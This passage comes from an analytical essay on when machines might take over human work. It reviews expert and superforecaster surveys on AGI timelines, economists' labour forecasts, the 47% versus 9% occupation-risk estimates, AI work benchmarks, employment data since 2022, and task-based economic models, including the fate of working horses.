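Assuming away collapse makes any probability below 100% more informative, because the gap must come from delay, technical failure or perhaps a ban, possibilities usually missing from the default argument. Under the original averaging method, the probability of HLMI reaches 80% only in 2110, so the researchers left on average a 20% chance that 87 more years of work without disasters would not produce machines able to do everything. As a group, they did not share the view that only collapse could prevent full automation, at least within about a century.

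### The 2026 panel on artificial general intelligence

More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's aim as mapping the full range of views among computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts.

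The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

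AGI in this sense is an easier target than HLMI in most respects. It could be reached while builders, cleaners and surgeons remained as hard to replace as ever. A system that did an accountant's work at four times an accountant's cost would also qualify, although a firm would lose money by switching to it. AGI could therefore arrive well before it is feasible to automate all work and, if the system is expensive, before it is feasible to automate office work.

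The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. If it does, the median expert's central date is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three quarters before 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a central date of 2047. Newspapers could easily report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but the date applies only to the 80% of cases in which AGI comes at all. Multiplying the two numbers gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance passes 50% somewhere in the late 2050s. (The multiplication is rough because it combines medians from two separate questions.)

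The panelists did not have to assume that science would continue undisturbed, so their 20% chance that AGI will not appear this century covers every possible cause, including war, prohibition and technical difficulty. There is no way to tell how much of the 20% they assigned to each.

It also covers the possibility that AGI exists but the panel doesn't agree that it does. The institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that AGI exists, rather than the probability of AGI itself. This is sensible because experts will probably still be arguing about borderline cases when such systems appear, and a vote gives the question a definite answer. But a forecaster then has to predict both the technology and her colleagues' opinions of it. If she expects them to keep raising their standards, she will give a later date than she expects for the technology itself.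 The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a survey planned to last three years, so a successor panel would have to hold most of the votes between now and 2100.

An earlier question of this type caused confusion. In the first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best description of the world in 2030. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute initially reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post by the pseudonymous writer titotal, shows why the two differ. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 70% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she still expects 10% to say it has. The average share she should expect is 0.1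 × 70% + 0.9 × 10%, or 16%, and the most likely share is 10%. Neither number has to equal her probability of rapid progress, and nobody could work out that probability from her answer alone. The institute corrected the wording of its report but said the main findings stood.

The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids this mistake because it asks for a probability. The same wave repeated a question from mid-2025 about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. Nine months of fast progress raised the averages only slightly among people who answered both times, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

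### What economists expect to happen to work

Forecasts of HLMI and AGI don't show how many people will still have jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) is a better source for that because it includes economists. It summarises answers from 69 leading economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, collected between October 2025 and February 2026.

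The researchers described three scenarios for 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. With moderate progress, it can finish coding tasks that would take a person five days and help run research laboratories with some autonomy, and robots can do basic chores. With rapid progress, it outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a company as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. The average economist gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47%, and rapid progress 14%. The economists answered before the mathematical breakthroughs of autumn 2026, and some might now give rapid progress a higher chance.

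The economists then forecast the US economy in each case. The labour force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, was 62.6% in 2025. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects it to fall to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attribute about half of the fall, some ten million jobs, to AI. Much of the rest would presumably happen anyway as the population ages. Without any assumption about AI progress, they forecast a rate of about 58% in 2050, well below the official projection of 62.2%.

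A participation rate of 55% would be a historic change for the United States, but it would be far from replacement in work. It would be almost nine-tenths of today's rate, even though robots in this scenario are faster than people at nearly all industrial tasks. Economists who expect this must think that replacement would come decades after automation becomes feasible. In their written explanations, some pointed to electricity and computers, which took decades to raise productivity, and others pointed to shortages of power stations and chips.

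The economists were far from sure, however. Their 80% range for participation in 2050, again assuming rapid progress, runs from 45.5% to 61%. Participation would barely change at the top of that range, while at the bottom more than a quarter of the present labour force would be gone. If the remaining 20% divides evenly between the two ends, there is a 10% chance that participation falls below 45.5%. Multiplying this by the 14% chance of rapid progress by 2030 gives about a 1.4% chance that both happen. That figure leaves out other ways the economists might expect such a drop to happen, such as slow AI progress until 2030 and rapid progress afterwards.

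The study also found that experts disagree more about what a given level of AI would do to the economy than about how capable AI will be. The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress combined, and the average AI expert gave 62%. Superforecasters, the most sceptical group, gave 55%. Learning that progress will be rapid would move the median economist's forecast of labour force participation in 2050 by only about three percentage points, while the 80% range within that scenario is more than fifteen points wide. That range measures how unsure the economists are, rather than how much they disagree with each other.

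This goes against a common picture of the debate, in which optimists about technology expect mass unemployment and everyone else doubts the technology. It also means that even accurate forecasts of AI capabilities would settle only the smaller part of the argument about jobs.

In LEAP's tenth wave, from June and July 2026, experts again forecast a recognisable economy even with impressive machines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. That expert gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. Growth might be much faster than 5% if machines had taken over nearly all work, so most of the panel seems to regard near-full automation as a remote possibility.

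### Forecasts against events

Some of these predictions can already be checked against results. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest software tasks a model can complete reliably, based on how many hours they take a human expert. At the start of LEAP's eighth wave, the best model could do tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success. The median expert predicted that the record would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster said 3.5. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That is more than nine-tenths of the level the median expert predicted for the end of the year.

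The same experts gave even odds that AI would reach eight-hour tasks by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. Going from the 3.1-hour record to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings. If the record doubled every six months, which is an assumption and not a METR figure, it would reach eight hours around the start of 2027.

Mathematics surprised the experts much more. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to solve a problem from a list of famous unsolved ones, such as the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the researchers surveyed gave a 50% chance of this happening within 27 years, or by about 2050.

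On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines long in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and that members of the Lean community certified it the next day. OpenAI had released a solution to another of the seven, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

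The Riemann proof doesn't strictly meet the survey's description, which required the machine to work "without more input from humans", because Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach before Claude went beyond Alpöge's command of the subject. But the proof comes close enough that the date of 2050 no longer seems about right.

In August and September 2025, only about a year before the event, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked an easier version of the question, whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially assist in solving one. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A single result can't show that the panel was badly calibrated. Forecasters also had a technical reason to give low numbers, because the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and some thought this made the early dates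 nearly impossible.

But many experts gave reasons about what the machines could do, and those reasons have held up poorly. Sceptics wrote that the problems needed deep conceptual breakthroughs, and that language models could only recombine known techniques. They noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Optimists answered that proofs are easy to check and that checkable problems suit machines. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, so some panellists did anticipate it, but the median did not reflect their view.

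Specialists in the field were no better prepared. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told the Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see even that result in his lifetime (*AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*). He called the full proof, which came six weeks later, "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

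Experts can also predict progress too early. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 survey and the later ones. For 15 of them, the later respondents gave later dates, which suggests that the 2016 respondents were too optimistic about many narrow skills. The same survey can contain some forecasts that are too early and others that are too late, so an adjustment that corrected the forecast for mathematics could make the one for folding laundry worse.

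### How much the opinions of experts can show

The usual defence of surveys, that errors cancel out, holds only when the errors are independent. If each researcher's date is off by 40 years in a random direction, the average of 1,714 researchers is off by only about one year. But if they have all read the same papers and share a mistaken idea about what is difficult for machines, and this makes all their dates fifteen years too late, the average is also fifteen years too late, however large the sample. The survey's narrow confidence interval measures only how well the sample represents AI researchers, not how well they predict the future.

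The respondents may not have realised how little they agreed. Only 10% of those asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical researcher about when HLMI would arrive, even though respondents' probabilities for mid-century ranged from almost zero to well over half. Respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia also expected HLMI about eleven years earlier than those with degrees from other regions. Differences in technical evidence are unlikely to explain this gap, because both groups publish at the same conferences.

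Superforecasters don't clearly predict better than subject experts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for a tournament on long-term risks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 shorter-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. That is a reason not to dismiss either group in favour of the other, but it is little evidence of whether either can predict 2050.

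Surveys do provide good evidence on a narrower point, which is whether informed people regard something as settled. They clearly don't regard full automation as settled, either as a certainty or as a fantasy. A commentator who says that "the experts" expect machines to be able to do everything by 2047 is leaving out most of what the experts said, and so is one who quotes 2116. (The same questionnaires asked about human extinction, with median answers of 5% or 10%, and those numbers deserve the same caution about wording.)

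It is harder to say how the surprise in mathematics should change the date for full automation, because that date depends on the slowest task. The researchers expected it to take 17 years, or until about 2040, for machines to be able to wire a house. If that forecast holds, full automation need not come any sooner, even if machines reach the mathematics milestone 24 years early. Understanding AI similarly suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

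But the researchers had expected mathematics to be automated late. Their date for machines solving a famous open problem was three years later than their date for machines doing every task, which is a contradiction. When they named occupations that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose ones in computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77 and healthcare with 56. Many of them had evidently expected work like their own to be automated last. Machines that solve famous problems with a mathematician's guidance haven't replaced mathematicians, but they have removed one of the main reasons these researchers had for giving a late date. If the late dates are still right, the reason will probably be other obstacles, such as physical work, reliability or cost.

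## Occupation estimates, tests of AI at work and employment records

Any date for full automation depends on the hardest task in anyone's job. Economists who study occupations instead estimate how many of today's jobs machines could do. Their best-known estimate is that 47% of US jobs are at high risk of automation. Three years later, another group used the scores behind that estimate and put the share at 9%.

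### How 47% became 9%

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne began with the skills they thought were hardest for engineers to build into machines: handling objects in cluttered surroundings, creativity, and dealing with other people. They thought engineers could already automate almost any task that needed none of these skills, given enough data.

Their data came from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the skills and tasks in each occupation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled by hand only the 70 occupations they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if they judged that computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, and a 0 if not.

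To cover the rest, they chose nine O*NET ratings that measure the difficult skills, including finger dexterity, originality, persuasion and how often a job involves cramped spaces. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict the labels from the ratings. It scored each of 702 occupations from 0 to 1, with scores near 1 for those whose ratings resembled those of the jobs labelled automatable. Occupations scoring above 0.7 accounted for 47% of US employment, those between 0.3 and 0.7 for 19%, and those below 0.3 for 33%.

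Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and predicting the labels of the other half, which they did a hundred times. Given one job labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it rated the first as more automatable about nine times in ten. So the labels follow a consistent pattern, but this doesn't show that they were right, because Frey and Osborne compared the predictions with their own group's judgements and not with jobs that machines had taken over.

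They also said they were not estimating how many jobs machines would take. They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, and gave the time frame only as "perhaps a decade or two". Because they ignored cost, a job could meet their standard even if automating it were not feasible.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title do different work. They used a survey in which workers in 21 countries reported their tasks. From the American responses, they estimated how Frey and Osborne's scores varied with a person's tasks, education and other characteristics, and used that relationship to predict a score for each worker. Only 9% of the Americans scored 70% or more. The share also averaged 9% across all 21 countries, ranging from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and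 Austria.

Bookkeeping shows where the difference comes from. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a score of 98%, so all of them count towards the 47% in the high-risk group. Using a further survey, Arntz and colleagues found that 76% of these clerks do group work or have face-to-face contact with people. Retail salespeople scored 92%, and 96% of them do such work.

The disagreement is about whether a little contact with people protects a job. Suppose ten clerks each spend nine-tenths of the week on ledgers and a tenth in meetings, and software takes over the ledgers. Nobody's job is fully automatable, but one clerk could attend all the meetings, and the employer could do without the other nine. The 9% estimate is too low if employers can rearrange work like this, but the objection to the 47% estimate is sound if each clerk has to know her own ledgers for the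 meetings.

The 70% cut-off also affects the result. Predictions from a statistical relationship usually bunch towards the middle, as they did here, so fewer workers pass 70% even if the average risk has hardly changed. The cut-off treats a clerk who scores 69% the same as a surgeon who scores 5%, so the result doesn't mean that 91% of jobs are safe. Both estimates also depend on the same 70 hand labels, which reflect what a group of researchers in Oxford believed about machines in the early 2010s.

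### Why exposure is not a probability

Language models changed which jobs looked vulnerable. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) had people and the model GPT-4 judge whether using GPT-4 could halve the time needed for each of more than 19,000 O*NET tasks. According to Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, they concluded that AI would affect the work of 80% of US workers, and at least half of the tasks for 19% of them.

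These are measures of exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. A task counts as exposed if a person can do it in half the time with a model's help, so people in exposed occupations may keep their jobs. Suppose workers in an occupation with 50% exposure spend half of a 40-hour week on exposed tasks, and a model halves the time those tasks take. The same work now takes 30 hours, and the effect on staffing depends on demand. If customers want no more of the work than before, the employer needs a quarter fewer staff. If a lower price leads them to buy a third more, staffing stays the same, and if they buy twice as much, it grows by half.

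People seem to use AI more in jobs with higher exposure scores. Schaal reports a correlation of more than 0.7 between the scores from Eloundou and colleagues and use of Microsoft's chatbot. He also built his own index from different questions and found a correlation of 0.72 with theirs. This second result is weaker support than it looks, because language models did the rating in both studies and may have made the same errors about work.

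In Schaal's index, managers, engineers and scientists are the most exposed, and workers in maintenance, farming and construction the least. Little more than a decade earlier, Frey and Osborne had ranked jobs nearly the other way, with most management and science jobs at low risk and many jobs in services and construction at high risk. Schaal finds no positive relationship between his scores and the indices that researchers made before language models. The ranking may soon change again, so a low score in 2026 is weak evidence that a job will be safe in 2040.

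### What happened to the jobs at risk

*Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper by Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), compares Frey and Osborne's scores with changes in employment in 70 occupations between 2019 and 2024. The average changes in the table below come from the paper. The medians and the shares of occupations that shrank are calculated from its figures for individual occupations.

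| Frey and Osborne's risk group | Occupations | Average change in employment | Median change | Occupations that shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3% | −3.5% | 58% |
| Moderate | 18 | −6% | −7.5% | 61% |
| Low | 16 | +8% | +0.5% | 50% |

The averages offer some support for the old forecast, since only the low-risk group grew. But small occupations can shift these averages considerably, because every occupation counts equally, however few people work in it. Employment in modelling, a high-risk occupation, rose by 131%. Without models, the high-risk average drops to about −6%, the same as in the moderate group. A few fast-growing occupations, such as prosthodontists (dentists who fit crowns and dentures), also pull up the low-risk average, while the typical low-risk occupation barely grew.

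The comparison is more informative about the speed of change. The high-risk occupations had an average score of 0.885, but eleven years into a period of "a decade or two", they had lost about 3% of their jobs in five years. The scores would have been a very poor guide to how soon jobs would disappear, though Frey and Osborne did not present them as one. Employment figures can't refute technical feasibility, because employers may not have bought the machines.

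Some occupations did shrink sharply. The number of telemarketers fell by 51% and the number of switchboard operators by 47%. Customer service representatives, whom Frey and Osborne had given a moderate score, declined by 7%, and interpreters and translators by 9%. These declines are consistent with machines taking over routine conversation, but they don't prove it, because the pandemic disrupted employment in the same years and the researchers had no comparison group unaffected by AI. Employment of mathematicians, for example, fell by 16% well before any AI system proved a famous conjecture.

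Broady and colleagues also looked at the occupations in which people had used Microsoft's Copilot most successfully. Employment in these rose by 4% between 2019 and 2024, while it fell by about 1% in the occupations where Copilot was least useful. If exposure to AI led directly to job losses, we would expect the opposite. But the data end in 2024, when most companies used chatbots as assistants, and employment in the most exposed group had just fallen from 8.66 million to 8.62 million.

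### Giving machines the work

A more direct way to find out what AI can do is to give it real work and have experienced people judge the results. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) did this on the largest scale so far in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They took 6,648 O*NET tasks for which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time, wrote up to two examples of each, and had 41 models attempt them. Workers with experience of the job then gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings on a nine-point scale. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits, an 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better than an average worker's.

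Across all the models, 60% of the answers were at least acceptable, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models went from 60% acceptable answers in the spring of 2024 to more than 70% in the summer of 2025.

The title refers to two ways automation could arrive. In a crashing wave, models quickly go from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, they get somewhat better at everything at once. Mertens and colleagues distinguish the two by how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In their data, a model that succeeds at 60% of tasks would succeed at about 53% of tasks ten times as long. They also fitted the same kind of curve to software and research tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete,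 and found a slope four times as steep. At that slope, the success rate would drop from 60% to about 34% for tasks ten times as long.

They think the difference comes mainly from the kind of work. METR's tasks tend to have one correct solution, while most office work allows many acceptable answers. If they are right, a sudden jump in programming ability would not necessarily bring an equally sudden jump in other work. Workers would get several years' warning, but few could escape automation by moving to a different kind of desk job.

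If the trend continues, the best models will give acceptable answers to between 88% and 97% of these tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat this as a fast scenario, because growth in computing power may slow. That caution looks less necessary after a year in which AI beat most experts' forecasts in software and mathematics. Even so, a model with an 88% success rate would be far from able to run an office unsupervised. If a job involves ten such tasks in a row and failures are independent, all ten succeed only 28% of the time at 88% per task, and 74% at 97%. Someone has to find the mistakes, and that person may need to know as much as the worker the model replaced.

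The study covers only the part of each job that a model can do in text. Models got their highest success rate, 69%, in installation, maintenance and repair, and one of their lowest, 49.8%, in law. The repair tasks were things like planning a job or writing one up, and none involved physical repairs, so these rates don't show that models are better at repair work than at legal work. Each task also came with all the information needed to do it, which is rarely true of real work.

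GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, uses assignments that take a professional seven hours on average. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which are the highest-earning mostly digital occupations in nine large sectors. An expert compares a model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with a human professional's, without knowing which is which. The best model in OpenAI's updated results won or tied about 74% of these comparisons. Because that figure includes ties, the share in which the model's work was judged better may be lower.

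The available results for the newest models are harder to relate to human performance. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, a ranking that includes models from autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The points are Elo ratings, which predict how often one model beats another. A ten-point lead means winning about 51% of the time, so the leading models are almost level, but the ratings don't measure how they compare with a human accountant or lawyer.

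Models do much worse on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of complete freelance projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page lists 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or roughly 25 hours each. Three evaluators judge by majority vote whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's. Scale Labs, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, reports 94.4% agreement between the evaluators.

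At the launch in 2025, the best AI agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. Eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 16.1%, Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety says the newest models automate substantially more real freelance work than their predecessors. The best score rose more than sixfold, but the human professional still did better on about five projects in six.

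The gap between 74% and 16% probably comes more from the assignments than the models, since the newer system got the lower score. A freelance project is several times as long, often involves images, sound or three-dimensional designs, and fails if one important part is unusable. Most jobs are even longer and messier. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even high scores on both benchmarks would not show that AI could fully take over a digital profession, because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. An employee also has to work out what the task is, notice when it has changed, and take responsibility for the result.

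### Employment since 2022

If AI were already replacing people on a large scale, employment records would show it. The most discussed evidence comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), who compared American workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Schaal reports that they found a 13% relative decline in employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. The decline was largest where people used AI to automate work rather than to help them do it.

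The 13% decline is relative to other occupations, so the share of exposed jobs lost may be smaller. Suppose employment of young people fell by 6% in exposed occupations and grew by 8% elsewhere. Dividing 0.94 by 1.08 gives 0.87, a relative decline of 13%, although only 6% of the exposed jobs have gone. *AI and jobs*, a review of the research by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), describes the 13% as a cut in hiring of people aged 22 to 25 by companies that adopted AI, but the figure measures employment. Hiring can fall much further than employment, because most people who already have a job keep it.

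Schaal reports that another study, by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025), used job advertisements to identify companies that had adopted AI, and found that these companies had cut their early-career hiring by 22% since 2023. Both research groups suspect that older workers are safer because they have tacit knowledge, which people pick up on the job and rarely write down. If so, a model trained on text would compete mainly with people whose knowledge comes from textbooks.

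In the studies that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed, the economic effects of AI in Denmark were smaller than 1%, which is evidence against a general effect. The United States could differ because its companies adopted AI faster or find it easier to stop hiring. But the American comparison between exposed and other occupations also has a weakness, because anything else that hit the exposed ones after 2022 looks like an effect of AI. Software companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates then rose, so young programmers might have had a hard time even without chatbots.

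More recent figures make it harder to dismiss the decline as a temporary correction. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20% since 2024. In a survey it cites, a third of organisations expected AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year, though almost half expected little or no change. In nearly every part of the business, expected cuts were larger than those already made. Managers' expectations are weak evidence on their own, especially when investors like to hear about AI savings.

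Freelance markets offer the clearest examples of substitution, since a client can stop ordering translations immediately without dismissing anyone. The review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reports that demand for easily replaceable skills such as writing and translation fell by 20% to 50% on online labour platforms, while demand for AI-related work rose. The number of employed interpreters and translators in the United States fell by only 9% over five years, but most of that period was before ChatGPT was widely used. The drop in freelance work may be an early sign of what will happen to employees, or freelancers may simply be the easiest workers for clients to drop.

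Stanford HAI finds no large-scale job losses in the aggregate data, and US unemployment was still low in mid-2026. The effect on young workers could be real and still be too small to show up in these figures. To use invented shares, if a twelfth of all workers were in their early twenties and a third of those had highly exposed jobs, a 13% fall in those workers' employment would remove about 0.4% of all jobs.

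The lack of disruption so far may also be a poor guide to what comes next. According to Stanford HAI, 88% of the organisations surveyed used AI in 2025, but the share using AI agents was in single digits for almost every business function. Agents carry out whole assignments without step-by-step instructions, so they are more likely than chatbots to replace employees. Employment records so far mostly measure the effect of giving workers a chatbot, so much larger job losses remain possible once companies adopt agents. However, the economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect only small declines in labour force participation by 2030.

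### Physical work

Nearly all of this evidence is about work at a computer. Frey and Osborne did include manual jobs, and doubted that engineers would fully solve the problems of perceiving and handling objects within a decade or two. Their doubt about creativity has proved much less accurate. In 2013 they thought machines were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations in the coming decades, and gave writers a score of only 0.038.

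Schaal explains this pattern with Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist whose timetable for household robots slipped. Abilities that feel effortless, such as walking or picking up a cup, took evolution a very long time to perfect, and nearly everyone has them. Mathematics is a recent skill, and people differ enormously in their ability. Schaal takes large differences between people as a sign that evolution has not optimised a skill, which leaves machines more room to overtake humans. The recent proofs in mathematics fit this account well. But it implies that machines will do physical work later, not that they will never do it.

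Robots have improved too. Broady and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that plays badminton and a humanoid, Boston Dynamics' Atlas, that uses a single AI model to walk, grasp objects and recover when it drops one. But these are demonstrations, and sales of industrial robots have not surged in the same way. According to Stanford HAI, worldwide installations were flat in 2024 and fell in the United States, Germany and Italy. China installed 54% of the total.

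Industrial robots replace people where companies install them. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared American regions whose industries had adopted robots to different degrees. According to Schaal's summary, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. If six in ten adults have a job, each robot eliminates roughly three jobs. At that rate, halving employment would take about 150 robots per thousand workers. This extrapolation is too long to be a reliable forecast, because companies use the first robots for the tasks that suit them best, and a general-purpose robot could have a very different effect from a welding arm.

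According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries are highly exposed to AI, compared with 0.4% in low-income countries. About a quarter of the world's workers are in agriculture, many on small farms with no paperwork to automate. Replacing most humans at work would therefore require machines that can plant, carry, cook and repair for less than local wages, which are very low in poor countries. Frey and Osborne give a precedent from the eighteenth century, when cotton producers at first mechanised only in Britain because wages there were much higher relative to the cost of machines than in other countries.

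## Economic models of when human labour stops being needed

Cotton producers compared the price of a machine with the wages it would save. Economists who model full automation make the same comparison for every kind of work at once and let wages change as machines spread. In many of these models, workers become much richer while machines take over most of their work, then lose nearly all of that gain when machines can do the rest.

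### The task model

Most of the models treat a country's output as the result of many tasks, each of which people or machines can do. Firms use whichever is cheaper. A restaurant, for example, has to cook, serve and wash up, and hiring more cooks won't help much if nobody washes the plates.

Economists measure how well one task can make up for another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If the price of one task rises by 1% relative to another, buyers use about σ% less of it relative to the other. Tasks are hard to substitute for one another when σ is below 1. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use a formula that looks like this for *n* equally important tasks:

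Y = A × [(y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + yₙ^((σ−1)/σ)) / n]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, A is overall productivity, and each y is the amount of one task that gets done. In their simulations σ is 0.5, which makes the formula much simpler. If A is 1, output is then the harmonic mean of the tasks:

Y = n / (1/y₁ + … + 1/yₙ)

A harmonic mean stays close to its smallest values. The harmonic mean of 1 and 100 is only about 2, so a huge amount of one task does little good if another is scarce.

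Suppose there are 100 tasks and 100 workers, each of whom can do one unit of any task per day. There are also enough machines to do the work of 900 people, but at first they can't do any of the tasks. Each task gets one worker, and output per worker and the wage are both 1. Then engineers automate half the tasks. The machines do 18 units of each automated task, and the workers, who now have only 50 tasks to cover, do 2 units of each of the others. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, output per worker is the harmonic mean of 18 and 2, which is 3.6. In a competitive market, the wage is then found by multiplying output per worker by the share of tasks left to people and squaring the result, which gives (3.6 × 0.5)², or 3.24.

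| Tasks automated | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.24 | 90% |
| 75% | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 90% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 100% | 10 | 1 | 10% |

Wages rise at first because the tasks that only people can do become relatively scarce. They peak at about 4.3, when machines can do 68% of the tasks, then fall as workers crowd into the shrinking share that remains. When machines can do 90%, people and machines both supply 10 units of each of their tasks, so an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine.

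More machines make the tasks that only people can do more valuable. Suppose there are 100 workers, and machines that can do the work of another 9,900 people. If 90% of tasks are automated, output per worker is 55 and the wage is about 30, so workers do a tenth of the tasks and receive 55% of the income. If engineers then automate the last tenth, output per worker rises to 100 but the wage falls to 1, which is what people earned before they had any useful machines.

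### Comparative advantage and the fate of horses

People could still find work after machines became better at everything, because of comparative advantage, the principle Herbert Simon relied on in 1960. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. The machine gives up five reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one, so if machines are scarce, they should write while people cook. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe a version of the argument in which people are like ants beside a superior AI. The AI might still trade with the ants, because doing their work itself would take time away from something better.

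In the same example, the machine's rent limits the cook's pay. If the machine rents for $10 an hour, it cooks a meal for 50 cents. The cook makes one meal an hour, so nobody will pay her more than 50 cents an hour. If the rent falls to $1, her maximum wage falls to 5 cents. Comparative advantage guarantees that she can find work at some wage, but she may not be able to live on it. That guarantee fails if the law sets a higher minimum wage, or if the kitchen space and supervision she needs cost more than her meals are worth.

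This is roughly what happened to working horses. The economic historian Gregory Clark, in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), puts their number in England at 3.25 million in 1901 and below two million by 1924. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. The horses were as strong as before, and farmers would still have used them at a low enough price, but Clark argues that this price no longer covered their feed.

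Horse numbers peaked in 1901, about seventy years after the first steam railway between English cities opened. Trains took over long journeys, but horses still had to cart goods to and from the station, so railways increased the demand for them. Their numbers collapsed only after lorries and tractors took over the remaining tasks. The wage column of the table shows the same rise and fall. This history is a reason not to be too reassured by high employment in the early decades of a technology.

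But horses, unlike workers, couldn't own shares in the companies whose tractors replaced them, vote for a pension or learn another trade, and their owners decided how many to breed. So although the comparison shows that the market value of a worker can fall below the cost of keeping that worker alive, it doesn't show that the human population would fall as the horse population did.

### Whether human tasks run out

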